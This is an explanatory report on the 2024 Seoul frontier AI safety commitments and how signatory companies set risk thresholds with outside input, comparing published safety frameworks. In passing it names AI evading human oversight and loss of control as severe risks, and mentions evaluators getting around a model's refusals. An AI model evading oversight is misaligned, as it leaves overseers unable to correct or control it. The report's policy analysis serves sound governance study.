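# The Seoul commitment to set AI risk thresholds with input from trusted actors, and how companies carried it out

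## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises that sixteen AI developers made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Four more companies have since signed. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework was to include thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, which the company would set "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate".

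The UK and South Korea co-hosted the summit, six months after the first one at Bletchley Park in England. A 2023 UK government paper on emerging safety practices had already recommended that developers specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular mitigations at each one, and prepare to pause if those mitigations were not in place. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, had published frameworks in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong. The Seoul commitment extended the practice to firms in six countries, including many that had not published a framework.

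The UK government's press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the original sixteen companies, and *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) gives each one's home country. The government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an update on 7 February 2025 that added more organisations. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named the four new organisations the same day.

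| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | On the list from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The country column matters because the commitments define an organisation's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For eleven of the twenty signatories, that is the US government. The UK co-hosted the summit and runs its own AI Safety Institute, but its government is not the home government of any signatory. Google DeepMind has its main office in London, but the signatory is Google. Advice that a signatory takes from the British government can therefore only count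 as input from another kind of trusted actor.

The agreement had no legal force and defined no specific threshold, as Sloan (2024) pointed out in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) mentioned it alongside earlier non-binding pledges, such as the safeguards that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had agreed with the White House the year before. There was also recent reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models for testing before release, but three had yet to give the AI Safety Institute that access, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Only some jurisdictions later imposed legal duties.

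The only firm deadline in the text was the next summit, in France, by which every signatory was to publish its framework. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, three days after the four newcomers appeared on the list. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models.

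### Paragraph II, phrase by phrase

In the second of the text's eight numbered paragraphs, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check whether a model has breached them or is getting close. Under a footnote, a company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context or some other factor, so long as someone can assess whether a model has crossed them. Where a company sets a threshold matters a great deal because, under paragraph IV, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below that threshold.

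The commitments use "should", which is weaker than "will", for how a company arrives at its thresholds. The thresholds should be "defined with input from trusted actors" and should align with international agreements to which the company's home government is a party (the Biological Weapons Convention would be an obvious candidate). The company should also explain how it decided on them and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The difference between "will" and "should" may not matter much in a voluntary text, but the drafters used both words, and the government's press release lost the distinction by saying that companies "will take input from trusted actors".

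The drafters defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "trusted actors". The phrase appears again only in paragraph VII, where it refers to the people with whom a company shares details too sensitive to publish. That use suggests that "trusted" means able to keep a secret, which would include a security agency but might exclude an outspoken critic. But nothing in paragraph II limits the term in that way, and advice on where to set a threshold need not involve any secrets.

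Paragraph II also leaves unclear who decides which actors are trusted, so the choice falls to the company. A firm could choose a national weapons laboratory, a paid consultancy or an industry association to which it belongs, and stay within the wording. Paragraph I, on risk assessment, does give governments a say in the choice of outsiders, since evaluations may come from "other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

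"Input" is just as vague. It could mean a month of joint work on a draft or one phone call. The text sets no minimum, and it doesn't require a company to get advice before fixing the threshold or to respond to advice it rejects. A company could even argue that it takes input whenever it reads a government's published guidance.

The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies the home government's role. The text does not define when a government's input is appropriate, and it never requires a company to consult its government before adopting a threshold. Either the company or the government might decide that the government lacks the expertise or interest to contribute.

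The commitment depends on what "intolerable" means. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that no common definition, scale or policy settles which risks are intolerable, and concludes that anyone who sets thresholds starts from an incomplete premise. Two companies could therefore consult the same agency in good faith while meaning different things by "intolerable".

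### Who does the defining

Several press accounts described a much larger role for outsiders. An article on Nordot reported that the thresholds "will be defined by trusted actors". Under the heading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France", Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* described the companies as coordinating with governments and others to define the thresholds. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described thresholds "developed in concert with" home governments and external evaluators.

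The wording does not support these accounts. The sentence about input is easy to misread because it states that thresholds "should be defined" without naming who defines them. But it appears in a list of things that the organisations will do, directly after the undertaking to set out thresholds, so the company defines them and the trusted actors advise. Further down, the Nordot article itself cites Maria Koskinen of Saidot, an AI governance vendor, who says that organisations determine their own thresholds and contrasts this with the EU's AI Act. Tech Monitor came closer, reporting that no common definition of the thresholds existed and that signatories had pledged to take input from parties such as governments or independent watchdogs. Tech Monitor added the watchdogs, as paragraph II names only governments.

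Some of the confusion may come from the Seoul Ministerial Statement, issued the same week, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and to work on proposals with companies, civil society and academics before the French summit. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement. The statement was a promise between governments, and the companies' own commitments do not bind any company to thresholds the governments might produce.

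### An input clause about thresholds, not hazards

The UK government's announcement of the ministerial statement gave examples of "severe risks": AI helping malicious actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and AI evading human oversight. The companies' text gives no examples and does not list hazards, the categories of severe harm that a framework tracks, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. The clause on input from trusted actors applies to the thresholds. Read literally, this means a company chooses its hazards alone and then takes advice on how much of each is too much.

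The text does not promise to ask outsiders which hazards belong on the list, but it gives them several ways to get one added. Under paragraph I, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those of independent third-party evaluators (organisations outside the company that test its models or review its risk assessments), and an evaluator may well find a danger that nobody had listed. The preamble includes a promise of external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, for "severe and novel threats". Under paragraph V, companies will take into account emerging science on identifying risks as well as assessing them. Someone whom a company consults about its cyberattack threshold can also point out a worse danger that the company has missed.

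Paragraph VIII concerns the disclosure of outside involvement more than the involvement itself. Signatories will explain "how, if at all" external actors take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework, and the company's adherence to it. A framework that omits a serious hazard is presumably not adequate. The examples of external actors are governments, civil society, academics and the public, a wider group than in any other paragraph. "If at all" means that a company may answer "not at all". It would then have met paragraph VIII in full and fallen short only of what paragraph II says it "should" do. The company must still give an answer, although paragraph VII allows it to withhold information if publication would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society.

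### From hazard to test, in the case of biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best documented example of how choosing a hazard differs from setting its threshold.

A company first decides that biological weapons belong on the list of risks its safety framework covers. The Frontier Model Forum names four features that make a risk suitable for such a framework: the model increases the danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines already allow; the harm could be severe and large in scale; there is a credible path to the harm, even if an unlikely one; and the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible.

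The next step is threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might misuse a model, for what purpose and by what steps. They describe each path from the model to the harm as a threat scenario. One scenario might involve people with little training who want to make a known agent, while another might involve a team of specialists designing a new one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* follows this order, from catastrophic outcomes to threat scenarios to the capabilities that would enable them, and it distinguishes state from non-state actors and high-skill from low-skill ones.

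The company sets a threshold only after that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists its member firms' thresholds as of May 2025. Anthropic had two, each covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. Anthropic assumed the attackers had money and up to a year, and compared what they could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources available in 2023. A model reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially increase the abilities of a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams.

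OpenAI's "High" level, like CBRN-3, covered models that could help novices create known threats, but OpenAI measured that help against the tools available in 2021. Its "Critical" level covered models that could help experts develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could run the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention.

If a company's only threshold were help for state programmes, a model could talk a novice through a known method without crossing it. By 2025, most of the Forum's members had converged on some version of a threshold for helping novices, and the Forum called this a consensus.

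Finally, developers test whether a model has reached the threshold. They use benchmark questions, red-teaming by biosafety experts, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. The Forum recommends judging the evidence as a whole, since one test will rarely be conclusive. It concedes that the right combination of tests is still unknown and that "significant" help has no agreed definition, so the developer has to decide how much help is too much. The framework also sets out how the developer should respond when a model reaches a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an if-then commitment. According to the report, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

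An outside biologist could influence almost any step in this chain. She might persuade a company to use 2021 as its baseline year, add a level for state programmes, define "significant" numerically, or run the uplift study with better controls. Any of these changes could matter a great deal for safety, but none would add a new hazard to the list. To do that, she would have to be involved earlier, when the company decides what to model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers do consult experts in fields outside the current scope of their frameworks, and that the frameworks allow for risks to be added as understanding changes.

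### Telling what the input changed

Outside input can thus affect a framework in one of four ways. It can add a hazard, meaning a category of harm the company did not track before, or remove one. It can calibrate a threshold, meaning set or move the trigger level for a hazard already on the list. Or it can affect only testing and safeguards, as when a third-party evaluator finds a way around a model's refusals and the company fixes it without changing the list or the trigger level.

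A new threat scenario under an existing hazard counts as calibration. So does a new level, such as CBRN-4 for a company that already tracked CBRN-3, because it sets a further trigger for the same harm. A company would add a hazard if it had tracked only biological and chemical weapons and then included nuclear ones, but not if it only split "CBRN" into four headings.

The evidence for any of these effects comes in four grades.

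| Grade of evidence | What the public record contains | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Named change | An outside party, by name, and a specific change that the company or that party credits to its advice | The input had this effect |
| Dated consultation | A meeting, review or comment round with a date, but no link to a change | Input took place; its effect is a guess |
| General statement | A remark that the company consults experts or governments, without names, dates or changes | The company claims to take input |
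| Silence | Nothing | Very little, in either direction |

Raman and colleagues published a very good record of how outside input widened the list of risks in their paper. Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. They held a virtual workshop on 16 December, named many of the participants, and reported that the feedback greatly influenced the revision, which extended the scope to harms such as large-scale discrimination. However, they also credit a draft EU code of practice in the same passage and do not attribute any particular addition to a particular participant, so the example falls slightly short of a named change by the table's standard. Theirs is also a university research paper, so they did not have a developer's commercial reasons for discretion.

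The Forum's brief on biosafety thresholds is a good example of the general statement. A footnote mentions expert discussions that included academics, industry and government, but it gives no date, names no participants and identifies no threshold that changed as a result. It can only be evidence of calibration, because the discussions were about where to set the threshold for a hazard that every member already tracked.

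A company's silence about whether it took outside advice is the hardest case to interpret. Talks with a government about weapons may be secret for good reason, and paragraph VII allows for that. But a company usually benefits from saying that a respected agency advised it, and the agency's name is seldom the sensitive part. The preamble helps somewhat, because signatories promised in it to publicly explain any change in their approach and the reasons for it. Silence about why a new hazard was added is therefore more significant than silence about an unchanged list.

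Anthropic and OpenAI had thresholds before the summit, so outside advice on those early versions cannot be a result of the promise they made in Seoul, though it can still show how companies use such advice.

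## Arguments over who should set risk thresholds

Setting a risk threshold is partly a matter of measurement and partly a judgement about how much danger other people should have to live with. The people who built the model may know best about the measurement, but knowing how to train a model gives them no special right to make the judgement. A developer's need for outside advice therefore depends on which part is in question, and most of the arguments about the Seoul clause apply to only one.

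### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which companies tend to conflate. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold, which other writers call a risk tolerance, states how likely and how severe a harm may be before it is unacceptable. Most thresholds in company frameworks, including Anthropic's CBRN-3 and OpenAI's "High", are capability thresholds.

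Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but they are only a proxy for risk. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well their targets can defend themselves. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. A company can therefore publish a capability threshold without saying how much risk it accepts, although the threshold it chooses implies a level of accepted risk.

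They recommend working in the other direction. The company would first set a risk threshold, then model threats, and then look for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold without safeguards. It would put that level in its framework and test its models against it. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they want the risk threshold to inform this choice but not determine it.

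Koessler and colleagues compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, where public authorities set the risk thresholds. US aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The researchers conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits on harm to outsiders, but that companies should set them if regulators don't.

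Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and few systematically analyzed costs and benefits. This precedent supports a public body's right to choose the level, but it doesn't provide a reliable method for choosing it.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company wants to know whether releasing a model would make an attack that kills 1,000 people too likely. It estimates that ten groups want to carry out such an attack, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in a given year, and that the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The added probability of a successful attack is 10 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Multiplying this by 1,000 deaths gives 0.01 additional expected deaths a year, or one per century.

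Whether that risk is too high depends on which limit is applied, and choosing between limits is a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues cite limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities treated 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The model's risk falls between the two, where regulators commonly require companies to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For fixed installations and tunnels, Swiss authorities treated 1 in a billion as unacceptable, and the model's risk is 10,000 times that limit.

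If an intelligence agency knew of 200 such groups instead of ten, the added probability would be 1 in 5,000, twice the level that the British authorities found unacceptable. This time the verdict would change because the facts were different, even though the values were the same.

The two parts aren't fully separate, because multiplying probability by deaths already involves a value judgement. It treats one attack that kills 1,000 people as equal to a hundred attacks that kill ten each. The Dutch nuclear limit gives larger accidents more weight. It allows a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of ten deaths but only a 1 in a billion chance of 1,000, which is a hundred times fewer expected deaths. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) goes further and argues that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. A limit on probability times deaths can't express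 that, because it always allows some probability.

Uncertainty creates a similar problem. A company could compare its threshold with its average estimate of how much a model helps an attacker, or with the upper end of the plausible range. Raman and colleagues list both options and recommend a larger study if the range overlaps the threshold. This statistical choice determines whether the company or the public bears the consequences of the uncertainty.

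### Three reasons for outside input

Developers have a commercial interest in lenient thresholds, which let them release more models sooner. Koessler and colleagues note that once a company has seen a risk estimate, it has strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. Setting the threshold in advance makes that harder, but it increases the incentive to produce a low estimate. In the example, the company could lower its estimate by assuming five groups instead of ten, without changing its limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it.

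Competition adds to the pressure. According to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 description of their frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic could reconsider their safeguards if a rival released, or was about to release, a comparable model without equivalent protections. OpenAI first had to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and both companies promised to stay more cautious than the rival. Such provisions are defensible because one company's restraint achieves less if others don't follow, but they also let the least careful developer influence other developers' standards.

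The commercial argument is sound, but it supports stronger outside oversight than the Seoul commitments require. A company with a motive to set a lenient threshold has the same motive to ignore advice to tighten it. If the conflict of interest is serious, an outsider should be able to overrule the company or at least publish a disagreement.

The best argument for giving outsiders a say in the value judgement is that the public bears the harm. However, the Seoul clause may not give the public a say. A weapons laboratory or a testing firm may be a trusted actor without representing anybody who would be hurt. A home government represents only its own country's people, but an AI-enabled attack could happen anywhere. Most signatories are American companies, and most of the people at risk cannot vote in the United States. Raman and colleagues point out that infrastructure damage a rich country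 could withstand might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

Koessler and colleagues describe the relevant information as split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on society's weak points and on the number, abilities and motives of attackers. Such intelligence can reverse a decision, as in the example of the 200 groups. This is a strong reason to consult a government about the estimate, but it doesn't give an intelligence agency special authority over how many deaths are acceptable. The argument also favours consulting any state with good intelligence, whether or not the company has its headquarters there.

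### The case for leaving it to companies

The industry's case rests on how young the science is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls risk thresholds the most direct link between risk and societal impact but "currently challenging to implement". Aviation regulators had crash data and understood how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers have little historical data and their models may fail in unprecedented ways. The Forum therefore presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise.

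One could also argue that companies, with expert advice, are best placed to set the levels. They know their models, and they can quickly correct a misplaced threshold, while a regulator might lock in a mistake. But the Forum's own brief says that risk thresholds should follow "a multilateral discussion", and its report on risk taxonomy goes further, leaving "the ultimate determination of acceptable risk-benefit tradeoffs" to inclusive public discourse and appropriate governance structures. The industry's own association thus concedes that the value judgement does not belong to companies alone. That leaves a case for letting companies handle the technical part while the public discussion takes place.

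That concession has little effect if nobody holds the discussion. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which deals more with high-risk uses of AI such as medical triage than with weapons, argues that society must decide what failure rates are acceptable rather than leave this to engineers or self-certification. It adds that no major jurisdiction had yet done so.

The science has not matured much in the meantime either. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still mostly use capability thresholds in place of explicit limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that thresholds are still worded too imprecisely to enforce consistently. The participants also saw a shortage of people who understand both a field such as biology and the state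 of AI, and the industry case depends on such advisers.

The youth of the science is also a reason to doubt capability thresholds, since a company that can't estimate the risk can't know that its capability threshold keeps the risk acceptable. The sensible response would be a wide margin of safety, which Raman and colleagues recommend. They suggest that for models whose weights anyone can download, a threshold might be set halfway to the level of a human expert.

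### Objections to relying on governments

A government may lack the expertise to set thresholds. Koessler and colleagues, who favour regulators, accept that checking a company's risk estimates would take great skill and that a regulator might have to produce its own. The relevant knowledge may also be spread across several departments. These problems are a reason to build government capacity, which Raman and colleagues propose to do through AI safety institutes. They are less serious for biological weapons, which governments have studied for decades, than for a model that escapes human control.

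A government might also favour its own companies. A national AI champion brings tax revenue, jobs and perhaps a military advantage, so its home government may share the company's reasons for wanting a lenient threshold and have others of its own. This argument rests on incentives, not a documented case, but the Seoul drafters chose the home government, which is the one most exposed to this temptation. Advice from several governments would be a better safeguard.

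Government policy can also change. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to report safety test results. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, eight months after Seoul. A company that had based its thresholds on the order would have lost its reference point, though a company can keep a threshold even after the government that advised it loses interest.

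Whichever advisers a company chooses, one objection is that consulting them can lend authority to a decision it has already made. If a framework mentions "experts and governments" without further detail, readers may assume that those experts endorsed the threshold, when they may have objected to it or seen it only the day before publication. Naming the advisers would help, but the most important disclosure is what they recommended and whether the company followed it. If the advice is secret, the adviser could at least confirm that it gave the advice before the company decided.

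### Proposals since Seoul

Raman and colleagues wrote their recommendations in response to the Seoul commitments and say risk tolerances "cannot be left to industry actors alone". For harms that build up across society, they propose that researchers and civil society assess severity, regulators set the acceptable level, and developers keep their models below it. They cite a 2024 survey of AI experts by Uuk and colleagues in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set thresholds.

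They are less definite about the levels themselves. For CBRN weapons, they propose that a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific papers and manuals, and they define "substantial" only as more than detectable. Their sample threshold for misinformation is an increase in reach of "x%". They say they offer a template and draw no red lines, so even the most direct academic answer to the Seoul commitment leaves the value judgement to others.

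*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept. It says no developer had explicitly set one as a probability and a severity, and it advises developers to consult the public and seek guidance from regulators where they can.

### Do the same arguments apply to hazards?

The arguments over who should set thresholds also apply to who chooses which hazards need them, and the argument about commercial incentives is stronger there. A company that leaves a hazard off its list saves the whole cost of testing for it, and critics have no published threshold to criticise, as they would if the company had set a lenient one.

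Choosing hazards also involves value judgements. The Frontier Model Forum's criteria require a harm to be severe, but somebody has to decide how severe it must be. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths, while a 2025 California law uses a figure of 50.

Koessler and colleagues explain that a threshold covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, because those scenarios make up a smaller share of the total danger. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast from rocket launches, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI company adopted the combined figure but tracked only one of three equally dangerous hazards, it could reach three times the limit without noticing. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that risk models that leave scenarios out may give only a lower bound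 on the danger. An adviser who sees a proposed threshold but not why its scenarios were chosen can't tell whether it is strict enough.

The Forum says that countries generally agree about the extreme risks that frameworks cover, whereas culture shapes how people see many other risks. If so, outside input may matter less for these frameworks. Such agreement is plausible for biological weapons, but a list confined to harms on which everyone agrees will leave out the contested ones, where a company's view is least likely to match the public's. Raman and colleagues want governments to draw up as complete a list as possible with academics, civil society, industry and the communities affected.

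Adding more harms to the list has a drawback, because the tests and halts in a safety framework suit a model that can help build a weapon better than one that gradually erodes trust in the news. Raman and colleagues accept this, suggesting that misinformation may call for limits on where companies deploy a model rather than a halt to its development. An outside adviser could therefore correctly identify a serious harm that doesn't belong in the framework.

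## What the published frameworks say about outside input

The twelve signatories with a published safety framework in December 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Google's framework comes from Google DeepMind, its AI research arm. Six others had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had issued a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither among the twelve.

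Nine of the eleven American signatories had published frameworks, as had Canada's Cohere and one company each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The three Chinese signatories had not, and neither had France's Mistral, although the deadline was a summit in France.

The number of published frameworks did not grow during the rest of 2025. METR (2025) counted the same twelve frameworks in March, a month after the Paris summit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, still counted twelve when they revised their study in March 2026. But some of the companies kept rewriting their frameworks. Anthropic's was at version 2.2 in December 2025 and has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

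A company can take outside advice without having a framework. In 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model only after two weeks of safety evaluation with "vetted security partners", as DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Those partners reasonably count as trusted actors, but they were testing a finished model. Zhipu also published the model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Unlike a threshold, scores alone don't show what result would have made the company withhold the weights.

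### The twelve frameworks compared

In its December 2025 report, METR quotes passages from all twelve frameworks on topics such as thresholds, accountability and updates. METR did not choose these passages to document outside advice, so a company marked "none quoted" in the table below may well mention advisers elsewhere in its framework. The OpenAI row is based on the company's own documents, and the G42 row also uses G42's announcements and a newspaper report. The Anthropic row describes version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026.

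| Company | Outside parties | Home government | Subject of the input | Firmness of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
| Anthropic | Experts and a compliance reviewer, all unnamed | US government, which Anthropic will notify | Testing and safeguards | "Will" for assessments, "may" before final decisions |
| Cohere | Customers | Government agencies, as readers of its documentation | Customers' own extra tests | Optional for the customer |
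| G42 | METR and SaferAI | Government agencies in general | Governance and safeguards; probably hazards | Past tense for help with the framework, "will" for a yearly review |
| Google DeepMind | Industry forums, unnamed | Authorities it aims to inform of serious risks | Hazards and thresholds, indirectly | "As necessary" |
| Magic | Experts and advisers, unnamed | None quoted | Testing, and the trigger for it | A commitment |
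| Meta | Experts, unnamed | None quoted | Risk assessment | "Where appropriate" |
| Microsoft | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
| Naver | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
| Nvidia | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
| OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum; academics and experts, unnamed | US government, as an adviser | Hazards, thresholds, testing and safeguards | "Where appropriate" or "may" |
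| xAI | Law enforcement | Agencies it may notify of an imminent threat | None quoted | "May" |

Only G42 and OpenAI name an organisation that advises them, and only OpenAI gives its home government an advisory role. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI mention informing governments. Telling a government about a dangerous model is useful, but it doesn't fulfil paragraph II, because the company is giving information rather than receiving it, and has already set its threshold.

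Outsiders may have little to advise on in three of the twelve frameworks, those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. METR finds capability thresholds in the other nine but none in these. The Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, but Naver, for example, sets a testing schedule. It aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has grown sixfold, which leaves open how much risk it would tolerate.

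### OpenAI: outside feedback on what to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how outsiders might affect a list of hazards. It covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decides what to track through a risk assessment and, "where appropriate", considers comments from the US government and its partners, associations such as the Frontier Model Forum, academics and outside specialists. According to the introduction, the same process defines the threshold levels.

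OpenAI therefore claims outside input on hazards as well as thresholds, which goes further than paragraph II. The claim is hard to check because OpenAI gives no dates, names no government department, and links no category to anyone's advice. OpenAI also qualifies the claim with "where appropriate", so it would still be true if the Forum had commented on only one category and the government on none.

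OpenAI is a little more definite when it explains why it revised the framework. It says that the past year's work, including "external consultations", gave it greater clarity on how to prioritise and approach categories of risk. OpenAI is therefore reporting that it has already received advice about hazards. But it also credits its own threat modelling, its work on new tests, outside research and other companies' frameworks, so the consultations might have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

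The most specific credit for outside input is in a footnote, where OpenAI writes that its five criteria for tracking a risk "were informed in part by Meta's recent Frontier AI Framework". OpenAI uses these criteria to decide which risks to track, and it leaves out persuasion on the grounds that persuasion doesn't meet them. The footnote comes close to naming a change that resulted from outside input, but OpenAI cites only a public document and doesn't mention any advice from Meta. If reading a competitor's policy counts as input from a trusted actor, this part of the Seoul commitment requires very little. Meta also has the same commercial interest in lenient thresholds as OpenAI.

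OpenAI's most concrete promise to consult the US government concerns nuclear and radiological weapons. If a model could help someone build one undetected, OpenAI would heighten its safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors". It also intends to ask national security officials how to assess such risks, because much of the necessary information is classified. However, OpenAI places these weapons in its "Research Categories", a second tier of risks that it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. The government would therefore advise on safeguards and on how to study the risk, but there is not yet a threshold for it to help set.

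Outside experts have less influence once testing begins. OpenAI will work with third-party evaluators if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, "may opt" to get an independent opinion on the evidence. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

### The same sentence before two lists

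OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, contains almost the same sentence about feedback. It adds the European Commission and "other government agencies" to the US government as parties OpenAI may hear from. The list of hazards that follows is quite different and covers cyberattacks, all four kinds of CBRN weapon, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

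OpenAI counts manipulation as a systemic risk in its legal document but excludes persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. The documents' different purposes explain this better than outside feedback does, since the feedback came from roughly the same parties. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI adopted a wider list of risks where it had to satisfy regulators, but its sentence about consultation stayed nearly the same. That is a good reason not to infer from such a sentence that consultation determined the list.

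The legal document also has a short section saying that OpenAI "may solicit" expert input to help assess risks or judge whether safeguards are sufficient, but the section doesn't mention choosing thresholds. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that its approach draws on METR's original proposal for such policies, which METR dates to 2023. METR can therefore claim some influence on the basic design that most signatories adopted, in which a company names a dangerous capability and ties safeguards to it. That influence predates the Seoul commitment and doesn't extend to any particular threshold.

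OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published just before the Paris summit, reported on the company's Bletchley and Seoul promises but did not name any outside advisers on thresholds. It named METR and Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, as partners that had helped strengthen OpenAI's risk assessments, and said that the US and UK AI safety institutes had tested two OpenAI models. It also announced that a new version of the framework would refine the company's risk thresholds, after a year in which OpenAI had gathered "expert feedback" among other things, but it did not say whose feedback. The only body it described as evaluating thresholds was OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group.

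In the update, OpenAI uses a phrase close to Seoul's "trusted actors". It calls the members of its Red Teaming Network "trusted external experts" and says they help identify risks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and society at large. These experts could notice a hazard that OpenAI had missed, but OpenAI describes them under external testing and doesn't credit them with any change to its categories.

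### G42: two named advisers

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, is the clearest case of a signatory taking outside advice while writing its framework. G42 says on its website that it built the framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI is a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In its press release of 6 February 2025, G42 (2025) adds that the two organisations' insights "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies". G42 names its advisers, says what they worked on, and describes their help as already given. Neither adviser is a rival developer, unlike Meta, which OpenAI mentions in its footnote.

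G42 credits METR and SaferAI with input on governance and risk mitigation, which concern how it handles a dangerous model, rather than on the hazards and thresholds that determine which models count as dangerous. Governance covers who supervises the framework, which at G42 is a board of four senior staff. Risk mitigation covers two sets of safeguards, each with four levels. One set protects a deployed model against misuse, starting with basic safeguards and adding measures such as real-time monitoring and prompt filtering. The other protects the model's weights against theft.

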